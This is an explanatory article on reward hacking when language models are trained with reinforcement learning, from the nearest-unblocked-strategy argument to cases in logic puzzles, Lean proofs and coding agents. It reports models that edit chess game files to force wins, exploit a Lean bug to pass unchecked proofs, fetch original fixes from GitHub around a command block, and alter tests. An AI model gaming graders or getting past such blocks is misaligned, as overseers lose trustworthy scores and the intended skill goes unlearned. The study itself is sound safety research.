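# Reinforcement learning on checkable answers and on open-ended agent tasks: how much room each leaves for loopholes

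## Loopholes, patches and the two kinds of training

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes many attempts at a task, something scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn to predict text before they go through RL. Developers first used RL on these models to make their answers closer to what people preferred. OpenAI then used it to train its model o1 on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and since then the large AI companies have used RL to make their models more capable on a widening range of tasks.

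In each round of training, the model writes several answers to one prompt. A grader, which can be a program, a test suite, a model or a person, scores each answer. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its output, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a training service that the company is winding down, summarizes the cycle as "sample, grade, update".

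A model learns from the differences between its attempts at a task. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training tasks, explain that a model learns nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A single success that came from a trick would meet that low bar, and training would then reinforce the trick, because the update depends only on the score.

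### Two kinds of grader

Suppose the task is to multiply 17 by 24. A short program compares what the model wrote with the developers' stored answer, 408, and gives a score of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. OpenAI's *Graders* lists this as a "string check". This check is the simplest case of a verifiable reward, a score from a program that compares the result with a known answer, runs tests or checks a proof.

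Now suppose the task is to write a report on the market for heat pumps. There is no stored answer to compare it with. So the developers pass the report to a judge, a language model that serves as the grader, together with a rubric: a weighted list of criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models in this way on medical, legal and finance tasks. On the medical ones they computed the score as

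$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $v_j$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. Weights can be negative. Say the heat pump rubric gives 5 points for correct sales figures, 3 for the main regulatory risk and 2 for a clear forecast, and takes away 4 for an invented source. A report with the right figures, a clear forecast and an invented source scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10, or 0.3. If the judge fails to notice the invention, the same report scores 0.7, and 0.7 is the number the model learns from.

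Many tasks mix the two. In OpenAI's worked example, a model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half the score comes from an exact match on "yes", "no" or "needs review", and half from a judge's mark for the written explanation.

Tasks also differ in their environment, meaning the files, tools and network access the model has while it works. Barber and Denain point out that most mathematics problems need no environment. Repairing a bug needs a code repository and a command line, and office work may need a copy of a spreadsheet program or a website. An agentic task is one in which the model uses such tools over many steps.

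A loophole is a way to score well that the task's designers would reject. Reward hacking is scoring well through a loophole, whether or not the model intends it. NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes it as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a special case of the false positive, which is a wrong solution that passes the tests. In reward hacking, the agent has actively exploited something, such as a leaked answer, while an ordinary false positive comes from a gap in the tests. The wider usage is more convenient for thinking about training, since the update is the same in both cases.

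### Patch after patch

When developers find a loophole, they usually patch it with a rule, penalty or technical change meant to close that one loophole. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* discusses what the model does next. Later authors credit the article to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and date it to 2015. Arbital was an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, and the forum LessWrong later took over material from it. Yudkowsky and others wrote most of that material between about 2015 and 2017, according to LessWrong's introduction to it, *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*.

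If plan X scores best and the designers add a penalty that they think covers everything bad about X, the new top-scoring plan may be the one most like X that does not trigger the penalty, called the nearest unblocked strategy.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI with the goal of producing human happiness. The story makes favourable assumptions: the programmers give the AI the goal they intended, they see its plans before it acts, and for most of the story it does not resist when they edit its goal. At first all goes well, and the AI organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As the programmers add computing power, the AI's options grow to include giving people heroin, which produces a lot of happiness by its measure. The programmers catch the plan in time and add a 100-point penalty for any event in which the AI administers heroin to humans.

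A slightly cleverer AI plans to administer cocaine. The programmers penalise every other drug on the schedule of prohibited drugs, so the AI starts researching a new drug that is on no schedule. With some work, they define a category that covers the AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug, and the AI plans to build a separate machine to do it. They extend the penalty to machines in general, and the AI plans to pay humans. They extend it again to all non-voluntary use of drugs that produce happiness, and the AI plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. They penalise persuasion, and the AI goes back to the rubbish. All seems well until the AI becomes capable enough that nobody can edit it against its will. It then notices that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates and look after the twitching bodies, an option that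 none of the six rounds of patching covered.

More generally, let $U_i$ be the AI's goal in round $i$ and $X_i$ the best plan it can reach under that goal. The humans dislike $X_i$, so they add a penalty $P_i$, and the goal becomes $U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i$. Under the new goal the AI chooses an acceptable plan until its options expand. Then the best plan becomes $X_{i+1}$, which differs from $X_i$ by about the smallest change that avoids $P_i$. Every patch in the story works when the programmers try it but fails later, when the AI is more capable, so a period without trouble after a patch is weak evidence that the problem is gone.

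This thought experiment shows only that the pattern is coherent, but a real case from the early 1980s looks similar. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules kept a minimum share of tonnage out of the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as the tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones from the rear. The tournament's directors rewrote the rule for 1982. According to Lenat's account, quoted in a reader's comment under the online post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed, and in one of the new ones a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet. This is a single case, reported by the program's own author.

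### When the pattern should appear

Yudkowsky did not expect this of every system. The article names three preconditions.

One is a search for whatever scores well, most obviously by an AI that chooses actions for their consequences. If one action that leads to its goal is blocked, a similar action probably leads there too. In RL, the training procedure does some of this searching even if the model plans nothing, because it draws thousands of attempts and reinforces those that score. In a comment under the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought it unlikely that anyone would build a goal-seeking AI and then restrict it with penalties, because a design of that kind "looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky replied that they perhaps disagreed about whether advanced AIs would maximise anything over a rich space of options.

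Practice has since moved somewhat closer to the design Christiano doubted. The Qwen Team trained a coding model on test results while a monitor penalised known shortcuts from a list, and a reviewer added new shortcuts found during training. This only partly matches that design, because the penalty acts on the training score and the finished model may not be maximising anything.

The search must also take place in a domain too rich for anyone to list the neighbouring strategies. *Rich domain*, a companion article, defines richness relative to human intelligence. The space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to search, and they cannot rule events out from what they know of how the domain works. Tic-tac-toe is not a rich domain. If an agent's goal penalises playing in the centre, a person can go through the whole game and confirm that no other square is equivalent to the centre.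 Nobody can do the same for a penalty on heroin, because some other chemical or trick will very likely serve almost as well.

The last precondition is that nobody has specified exactly what they value. Chess does not meet this condition. The game is too complicated for human players to say for certain which moves are winning, but a chess program can recognise a won position without error, so its programmers never have to patch its definition of winning. Patching its moves could still fail. Yudkowsky imagines an early, weak program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If the programmers forbid that, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge.

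Neither safeguard exists in the real world, where people can't list the options or state exactly what they want. Yudkowsky observes that "poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it describes is enormously complicated, and a list of bad examples is unlikely to define it precisely.

A model might still learn the general rule from the examples. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owners forbid breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and so on through the colours. It would be better to treat the patches as examples from which the robot infers that it should not break vases. This is a serious possibility because neural networks do generalise from examples, but the rule they infer may be slightly wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the case of a model that has learned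 both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its notion of honesty differs even slightly from the human one, and it can think of enough ways to make money, some of those ways will fit its notion of honesty but be dishonest by human standards.

### Room for loopholes

Chess counts as a safe case only if players can do nothing but make legal moves. Yudkowsky's *Logical game* distinguishes logical chess, in which the rules of the game are the only laws of physics, from chess between two people in a room. Checkmate is just as well defined in the room, but a player has more ways to reach it, such as bribing the opponent, drugging them, or moving the pieces when they are not looking. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* adds bribing the referees and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated.

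Language models have done something close to this. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, told models to win against a chess engine. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 often hacked the set-up without any prompting, while the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview model manipulates game files to force a win against Stockfish* describes how o1-preview edited the text file that held the position, and the engine forfeited. The models were being tested, not trained, but a training grader that checked only the result would have given this win full marks.

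The room for loopholes in a task is the set of behaviours that the grader accepts, the designers would reject and the model is able to find. In symbols,

$$L = (A \setminus I) \cap F$$

with $A$ for what the grader accepts, $I$ for what the designers intend and $F$ for what the model can find. The three parts move separately. A stricter grader shrinks $A$. Cutting off the network shrinks $F$, because the model can no longer reach whatever was there. A more capable model enlarges $F$ while everything else about the task stays the same, and this is what drives the happiness story: the programmers kept cutting pieces out of $A$ while their own upgrades enlarged $F$. Size is not quite the whole of it, either. A single loophole that one attempt in a hundred stumbles on will do more to a model than a thousand that no attempt ever reaches.

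You can roughly estimate how large $L$ is for any training task by asking how precisely the grader identifies success and how many routes to a passing score the environment offers.

A grader that makes no mistakes can still reward a model for an answer it didn't work out. For 17 × 24, a correct answer is nearly enough to show that the model can do the arithmetic. For a hard competition problem whose answer is a whole number, the grader still only compares two numbers and makes no mistakes. A model without tools has to work the answer out, remember it or guess. A model with a web browser can also look for a posted solution, so its score no longer shows that it can do the mathematics. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees worried that a model "might cheat by searching up a solution". In one set of the Qwen Team's software tasks, attempts that retrieved existing solution material passed the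 tests 72% of the time, against 60% for all attempts. Such attempts were only about 4% of the total, but RL is designed to make higher-scoring kinds of attempt more common.

A model can also earn reward by guessing. On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing will get about a quarter right, which is why OpenAI's fine-tuning guide tells developers to make their tasks "guess-proof". An answer key works as a whitelist, which the Arbital article recommends over an ever-growing list of prohibitions. But the key only restricts which answers are accepted, so a model can still reach them by any method.

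The grading can also leave loopholes when the environment has none. If the model writing the heat pump report had no files, browser or command line, the environment would offer nothing to exploit. But any wording that convinced the judge of something false could still earn a passing score, as the unnoticed invented source did.

Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to the training that AI companies actually do. If that training mostly resembles logical chess, with an exact test of success and few ways around it, the list of loopholes is short and patches may suffice. If it mostly resembles the real world, the original argument predicts that patches will keep failing as models improve. People who build training tasks have reason to lean either way. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task, and one said that achieving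 it takes "many many iterations", but Barber and Denain also report that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year. The Qwen Team has had some success with its own monitor but still holds that reward hacking is "not a bug that can be patched".

The disagreement matters most for the training that leads to transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution (Muehlhauser 2019, *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*). Forecasts differ on whether companies will build it mainly by training on tasks with an answer key or on long projects that somebody has to judge.

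## Mathematics and logic answers checked by a program

A model that answers a mathematics or logic question usually has no tools, so the only loopholes it can exploit are differences between what the grading program checks and what the designers wanted. Researchers have found several such loopholes.

### A list in place of a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a loophole in a set of logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains, with details such as the colour of each car, and states which trains go east and which go west. The model has to write the shortest logical rule that covers every eastbound train and no westbound one. Each model tried 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels.

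In the paper's smallest example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". But a model can also write "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", which only repeats the question.

The grader can't look for the exact words of the good answer, because the same rule can be written in many ways. Graders usually apply the model's answer to the trains in the puzzle and compare the resulting labels with the correct ones. Helff and colleagues call this extensional verification, and both the red-car rule and the list pass it. Their stricter check, isomorphic verification, first renames every train and car but leaves colours and other attributes alone. When train 0 becomes t1 and train 1 becomes t2, the red-car rule still labels t1 eastbound but not t2, so it passes. The list fails because it labels only train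 0 and train 1, and the renamed puzzle has no trains with those names.

The researchers ran both checks on every answer and counted a shortcut whenever an answer passed on the original puzzle but failed on the renamed one. In the table, "solved" means the answer passed the stricter check.

| Model | Verifiable rewards in training | Hardest tier solved | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
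| GPT-5 | presumed | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | presumed | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | presumed | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | presumed | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | presumed | 3% | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | yes | 2% | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | yes | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | no | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | presumed not | 1% | 0 |

GPT-5 nano took the shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles. The eight models that Helff and colleagues classify as trained without verifiable rewards never took it.

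GPT-5 mini at high effort solved nearly all of the 500 easier puzzles with real rules, and 82 of its 83 shortcuts came in the harder half. If it had misunderstood the instructions, it would presumably have written lists on the easier puzzles too. In one answer, GPT-5 phrased such a list as a rule, writing that a train goes east if it contains any of a series of named cars. Helff and colleagues see a possible pressure towards concealment here, but this is hard to establish from the output alone, because the puzzle demands a rule and a model that can't find one may just be filling in the required form.

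The comparison between models is only suggestive, because the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models trained with verifiable rewards took no shortcuts. They therefore also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps each, using the ordinary check as the reward for one and the stricter check for the other. In the first run, the two checks gave similar scores until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the stricter score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the ordinary check caused the shortcuts, at least in a small model on one kind of puzzle.

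More capable models did not always exploit more loopholes. GPT-5 took 4 shortcuts and the much weaker GPT-5 nano took 368, probably because GPT-5 could find the real rule more often. But giving GPT-5 mini more time to think raised its score on the hardest puzzles from 8% to 44% and its shortcuts from 0 to 83. A model seems to take the shortcut when it is capable enough to think of it but can't find the real rule.

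Renaming the trains closes one loophole, but a model may still be able to list the eastbound trains by their attributes instead of their names. Its rule might say that a train goes east if it has a short red car and a long blue one, or if it has three green cars, and so on. Such a list survives renaming because the attributes stay the same. Both checks would accept it, so the gap between the two scores would not reveal it. A grader could catch most such lists by trying the rule on trains the model had never seen.

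### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A student can simplify 16/64 by cancelling the two sixes and get 1/4. The method is invalid, but a program that checks only the final answer gives it full marks.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) puts the problem in symbols. Attempt $y_i$ consists of reasoning $c_i$ and a final answer $a_i$, and the reward $R(y_i)$ is 1 if $a_i$ is correct and 0 if not, whatever $c_i$ contains. Training then adjusts the model in proportion to

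$$\hat{A}(y_i) = \frac{R(y_i) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average reward over all attempts at that problem, and $\sigma$ measures how widely those rewards vary (their standard deviation). If two attempts out of four are right, both of those get +1 and the others get −1. The attempt that cancelled the sixes gets the same +1 as an attempt that divided top and bottom by 16.

As the paper's title indicates, training of this kind can still encourage correct reasoning, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Suppose half of a model's attempts are sound and succeed 90% of the time, while the flawed half succeed 10% of the time. Then nine in ten of the attempts that training reinforces are sound. But if a problem is so hard that only one attempt in a hundred is sound, and sound attempts still succeed 90% of the time while flawed ones succeed 2% of the time, more than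 two-thirds of the reinforced attempts are flawed.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, trained with rewards for final answers only, on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers. As the model made more attempts per problem, its pass rate judged by final answers kept improving. The pass rate that also required correct reasoning was significantly lower and seemed to level off as attempts approached 64 per problem, so beyond some point extra attempts mostly added right answers that the reasoning did not support. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested written reasoning by giving it, along with the question, to a separate model and asking that model to predict the answer. As the title states, rewarding the outcome does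 not guarantee that the reasoning holds up.

One remedy is to score the reasoning too, as the "rubric rewards" in the first of those titles do. But the grader then includes a judge, with a judge's weaknesses.

Final-answer checkers also reject some correct answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested common checkers on correct answers that had been reworded without changing their meaning. One checker judged every input and wrongly rejected 4.8% of them. Another was right on every input it judged but returned no verdict on 12.7%. Wrong rejections penalise correct work but give the model nothing to exploit. They do tempt developers to make the checker more lenient, which can let it accept wrong answers that the stricter version rejected.

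### Proofs that a program checks step by step

Formal proof removes, in principle, the problem of unsound reasoning. The model writes its proof in the language of a proof assistant, a program that checks every step against the rules of logic. In Lean, the most popular proof assistant, a component called the kernel does the final checking, and a much larger body of software translates what the user writes into a form the kernel can read. The reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if not.

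*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this way, with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. In each round of RL, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems. DeepSeek then tested the models on 658 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The large model solved 49, and the small one solved 13 that the large one could not. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", the paper reports that the small model often used a particular pair of library functions for cardinal numbers, which measure the size of sets, and that the large model did not.

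On 5 May 2025 Rute (2025) pointed out in the Lean community's chat that these functions could trigger a bug. Lean's `apply?` command searches the library for a theorem that might help with the next step. If someone leaves it in a finished proof, Lean fills the hole with a placeholder called `sorry` and normally warns that the proof is incomplete. The cardinal functions could cause a second error that stopped Lean before it printed the warning or sent the theorem to the kernel, so Lean reported no errors in a proof it had not checked. One problem asks for a proof that $ab \le n$ for certain matrices. The small model restated both sides as cardinal numbers, wrote `apply?` where the inequality needed an argument, and converted the result back.

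Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, count at least three of DeepSeek's claimed proofs that relied on the bug. According to Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, DeepSeek's own report now connects the pattern with a fault in Lean 4.9.0, the version the company had used. Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the small model learned to exploit the bug in training and the large one did not. That is plausible, because both models were trained with the same kind of RL, with Lean's verdict as the reward, but the published proofs alone can't settle it.

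In August 2026, Vamshi and Yang ran the small model on Lean 4.15.0, a version without the repair. They compared plain sampling, at 128 attempts per problem, with a search that steers towards attempts Lean accepts. They then had Lean list every assumption behind each accepted theorem and discarded the proofs that relied on the placeholder. This cut the number of solved Putnam problems from 18 to 10 for plain sampling and from 44 to 25 for the search. The search produced more than twice as many false proofs as plain sampling, 19 against 8, but genuine proofs rose in about the same proportion, so the search did not favour the trick. Two other provers produced no false proofs of this kind. The trick also never worked for the DeepSeek model on physics problems, and Vamshi and Yang think the model knew too little formal physics to use it.

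*NanoProof* (2026) reports a similar fault in another part of the software around the kernel, an interface that lets a program build a proof one step at a time. An old version skipped a kernel check on some steps, and the prover found 12 incorrect proofs that passed. The developers added a check for each new step. They also run every finished proof through Lean itself, without the interface, which is more robust because it does not depend on knowing where the interface's faults are.

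### Faults in the kernel

Checking proofs with Lean's kernel works only if the kernel is correct. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug allowed a proof of "False", from which any theorem follows. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

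Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The disproof exploited another kernel bug. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False on 28 July, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour. Comparator also failed to catch the bug. Nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have it, but according to Lean's release notes, Kumar had shown how one proof could exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

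The August version, Lean 4.33.0, fixed several more kernel faults, at least one of which affected Comparator. In September the security firm Trail of Bits, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), described a tiny bogus proof that Lean accepted because of a fault outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up strings. Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, closed three more ways to prove False that OpenAI's internal models had found. Nanoda also accepted one of those bogus proofs. The release also added kernel checks that did not correspond to any known bug.

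This looks like the sequence of patches in Yudkowsky's story, except that people were looking for these faults, with AI help, and nobody has shown that a model found one in order to score well in training. All three September faults needed specially constructed input that ordinary Lean source code does not produce. A training grader that accepts only plain proofs, exports them and checks them with several independent programs would be much harder to exploit than the one DeepSeek used.

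*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a September 2026 post by two specialists, Max and Thomas, includes a $256 bet. Max bets that within a year an AI-generated proof of a significant result will pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before someone finds the flaw. RL consistently produces models that cheat, Max argues, and companies will train heavily on Lean because it is the best checkable domain. Max is unsure whether OpenAI's models found their bugs in a deliberate search or while reward hacking.

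Thomas, who writes software that extends Lean, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but bets that experts will catch them quickly. His main reasons are the skill of the Lean community and the visibility of proofs. Any bogus proof has to pass through an exported file that contains no executable code and that people can inspect in many ways. The Collatz "disproof" produced an error as soon as someone wrote out its key definition as ordinary source code. A supporting argument is that Lean is finite and the community collectively understands nearly all of it. If so, Lean does not meet Yudkowsky's precondition of a domain too rich for people to search. A run of new faults in eight weeks shows that the search was far from complete, but its scope is limited, and each repair narrows it slightly.

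### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Even a sound kernel verifies only the statement as written in the file. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from CombiBench, a set of competition problems translated into Lean. The original problem concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is $N$. To express "shortest", the translator wrote that no number smaller than $N$ is a period. But 0 is smaller than $N$, and in Lean every word has period 0, since shifting it by nothing leaves it unchanged. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and a model proved the theorem by deriving False from them. The proof was valid, so the kernel correctly accepted it. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the statement by requiring the smaller number to be above 0.

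Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five such benchmarks, about 10,000 problems with many duplicates, and found 398 defects that a program could confirm. Half of them were in one benchmark, which declared facts as axioms that a prover could cite as given. Many defects make a problem impossible, which wastes training time, instead of making it easy in a way that rewards a trick. In a sample of 20 flawed problems, two provers solved none, and after corrections one solved three and the other solved two.

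Unlike the `apply?` bug, mistranslated statements have no single repair. Someone has to compare each formal statement with the original. GPT-5.2 could help. In a test on 92 problems, it caught 91% of the known mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were right. Experts miss such errors too. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, settled problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the trivial proof appeared.

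Bad formal statements matter more in training than in the proof of a single famous theorem, because training uses too many statements for any expert to read them all. DeepSeek enlarged its training set with problems that software had translated into Lean. If a bad statement can be proved with an easy trick, training can reward that trick many times.

### Long proofs, short statements

OpenAI's 2026 release of ten mathematical results with Lean certificates shows how far exact checking can go when people read the statements. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, however long or strange they are. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that the release lists twelve main theorems, so a reader who wants to check the translation into Lean has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. OpenAI's file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents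 had done the reviewing at that point.

Researchers have also applied the method to working software. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about the whole kernel of xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. The proof was written with AI agents in 102 days and has about 1.6 million lines in the Rocq proof assistant, compared with 6,657 lines of code in xv6. The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal description of the processor on which the proof relied. They stress that they proved one precise theorem, not the vague claim that xv6 is "correct or bug-free".

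Proofs about software have a gap that pure mathematics does not, as the error in the processor description shows. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) notes that a proof about a program is about a mathematical model of how the program runs. If the real machine behaves differently, the system can fail even though the theorem is true. An AI rewarded for provably safe software could in principle look for such differences, and improving the kernel would not stop it.

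Exact checking therefore works much better for long proofs than for large numbers of statements or for goals that are hard to state at all. For most software, nobody has written a theorem specifying what the program should do, and developers check it with tests instead.

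## Software repairs graded by tests

A test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test suite therefore checks only a sample of what the code does, whereas a proof covers every case. Suppose a function should report whether a year is a leap year, and it is tested on 2023, 2024 and 2025. A function that returns "yes" for every year divisible by 4 passes all three tests but is wrong for 1900. A function that returns "yes" for 2024 and "no" for everything else also passes, but it is wrong for every other leap year.

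A model repairing software also has more ways to get a passing score than one answering a mathematics question, because it often has the project's history and may have internet access.

In 2026, the Qwen Team, which develops language models for the Chinese company Alibaba, published three accounts of training on such repairs. Together they show how the team found and patched loopholes over several months.

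### From an old code change to a training task

The tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. When a user reports a bug there, a programmer can answer with a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests for the bug. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Qwen Team turns an old pull request into a task. A language model separates the fix from the new tests. The team then restores the project to its state before the fix, and the model in training has to write its own fix from the bug report. An AI agent prepares a runnable copy of the project and a script that runs the tests. The script returns a single pass or fail, which is the reward.

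The team accepts a script only if it fails on the project with the bug and passes on the project with the original fix. If the script gets either case wrong, the agent tries again. The team made 807,693 tasks this way from more than 52,000 projects.

The agents that built the tasks also found a loophole. Some of their scripts told the two versions apart without running any code, by searching the source files for words that appear only in the fix. Training on such a script would reward a model for including those words, whether or not the program worked. The team therefore had a language model read each script and reject this kind while the agent could still write another. In a trial on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that separated the two versions 85% of the time, but the figure fell to 78% once the rejected scripts no longer counted.

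Real tests can still check the wrong thing. *The Verification Horizon* includes a task whose whole instruction is "do-while loop", although its tests also require an operator that the instruction never mentions. In another task, the tests require an output message that contains a spelling mistake. A programmer who worked honestly from the instructions would fail both. Such tasks harm training if the agent can find the original change, because copying it is almost the only way to pass, and nearly all the rewards go to attempts that copied.

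To find these tasks, the team built a judge that explores the project, reads the tests and compares them with the instruction. On a hand-labelled set, with the original fix as a reference, the judge approved 87% of the tasks whose tests met the standard for matching the instruction, and 76% of the tasks it approved met that standard. After the team removed the tasks the judge rejected, RL gave better results on two benchmarks and about the same on a third.

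### Leaked history, then the network

Git, a version-control program, stores every saved version of a project. If someone downloads a project and sets it back to the day before a fix, the later versions, including the one with the fix, usually stay on the disk, and one ordinary command can list them. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to delete the link to the online original and the labels that point to other versions.

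This worked until the later stages of RL, when the model began to reconnect its local copy to GitHub, download a fresh copy of the project, or fetch the history with a general download tool. Cutting off the internet would have stopped all of this, but the team thought that unreasonable because agents need a connection to install packages and read documentation. Instead, it blocked any command that contained both a link to a GitHub project and a word that indicates network access, such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent that the action was prohibited. After reading attempts by hand, the team concluded that reward hacking was "effectively eliminated".

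This is close to Yudkowsky's pattern. The model could no longer read the fix from disk, so it fetched it from where the disk copy had come from. It did not need to plan this, because RL reinforces whatever passes the tests.

The June paper shows agents looking up solutions again, this time during the training of a different model, Qwen-Turbo. In one example, the agent worked out which pull request had fixed the bug and requested its text from a second GitHub address that serves only the differences between versions. A rule that looks for ordinary project links could easily miss that request. The example shows that a rule about the wording of commands covers little when the same file is available at several addresses. It does not show that Qwen-Turbo learned to get around the earlier rule, because the two reports concern different models.

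### Which shortcuts still paid

By June the team had also removed later versions from each project's history more thoroughly and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. It then used an automated reviewer to label suspicious behaviour in Qwen-Turbo's attempts at the training tasks. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests | Compared with all attempts |
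|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching the original fix | 4.3% | 72.3% | +12.4 |
| Searching online for details of the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% | +1.7 |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% | −3.4 |
| Reasoning about how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% | −3.6 |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | −8.4 |
| Altering tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% | −12.7 |
| Altering the test set-up | 8.3% | 41.5% | −18.5 |

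The team takes this as a sign that its changes to the environment worked. Searching the history no longer helped, and attempts that altered the tests did worse than average. Only the two behaviours that went outside the environment were still correlated with success.

That reading is plausible, but the table can't establish it. A model may alter tests mostly when it is stuck, in which case the low pass rate reflects hard tasks more than a good defence. The labels are also broad. The paper's example of altering tests is an agent that added a new test file to the web framework Django, against its instructions, perhaps only to reproduce the bug. Its example of altering the test set-up is an agent that planned to add a marker to skip certain tests on some versions of a library, which a careful programmer might also do.

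A behaviour may persist even if its average reward is low. On a task where honest attempts almost never pass, training would reinforce altering the tests even if that worked only one time in ten.

The team worried most about the 4.3% of attempts that fetched the original fix. It had already closed the routes it could find in the environment, and the remaining risk depended on what the agent decided to look for.

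### Training with a monitor

The team responded by scoring how the agent worked as well as the result. A monitor compares each attempt's commands, network requests, opened files and final change with a list of known shortcuts. If it finds a match, the training procedure reduces the reward for that behaviour. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer reads a sample of new attempts, giving priority to those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and the team adds any recurring new shortcut to the list.

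The team trained Qwen-Turbo with and without this monitor and tested both versions on three benchmarks from the SWE-bench family, which consist of real bug reports from public projects. SWE-bench Verified has 500 human-screened tasks, SWE-bench Multilingual covers nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Pro has longer and harder repairs. Passes that triggered the monitor are called "hacked" and the rest "clean". The raw pass rate, which is all that the tests measure, is the sum of the two.

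| Benchmark | Training | Clean passes | Hacked passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | no monitor | 36.49% | 41.35% | 77.84% |
| SWE-bench Verified | monitor | 64.98% | 0.70% | 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | no monitor | 50.73% | 23.76% | 74.49% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | monitor | 66.33% | 0.84% | 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | no monitor | 33.43% | 20.61% | 54.04% |
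| SWE-bench Pro | monitor | 50.27% | 0.13% | 50.40% |

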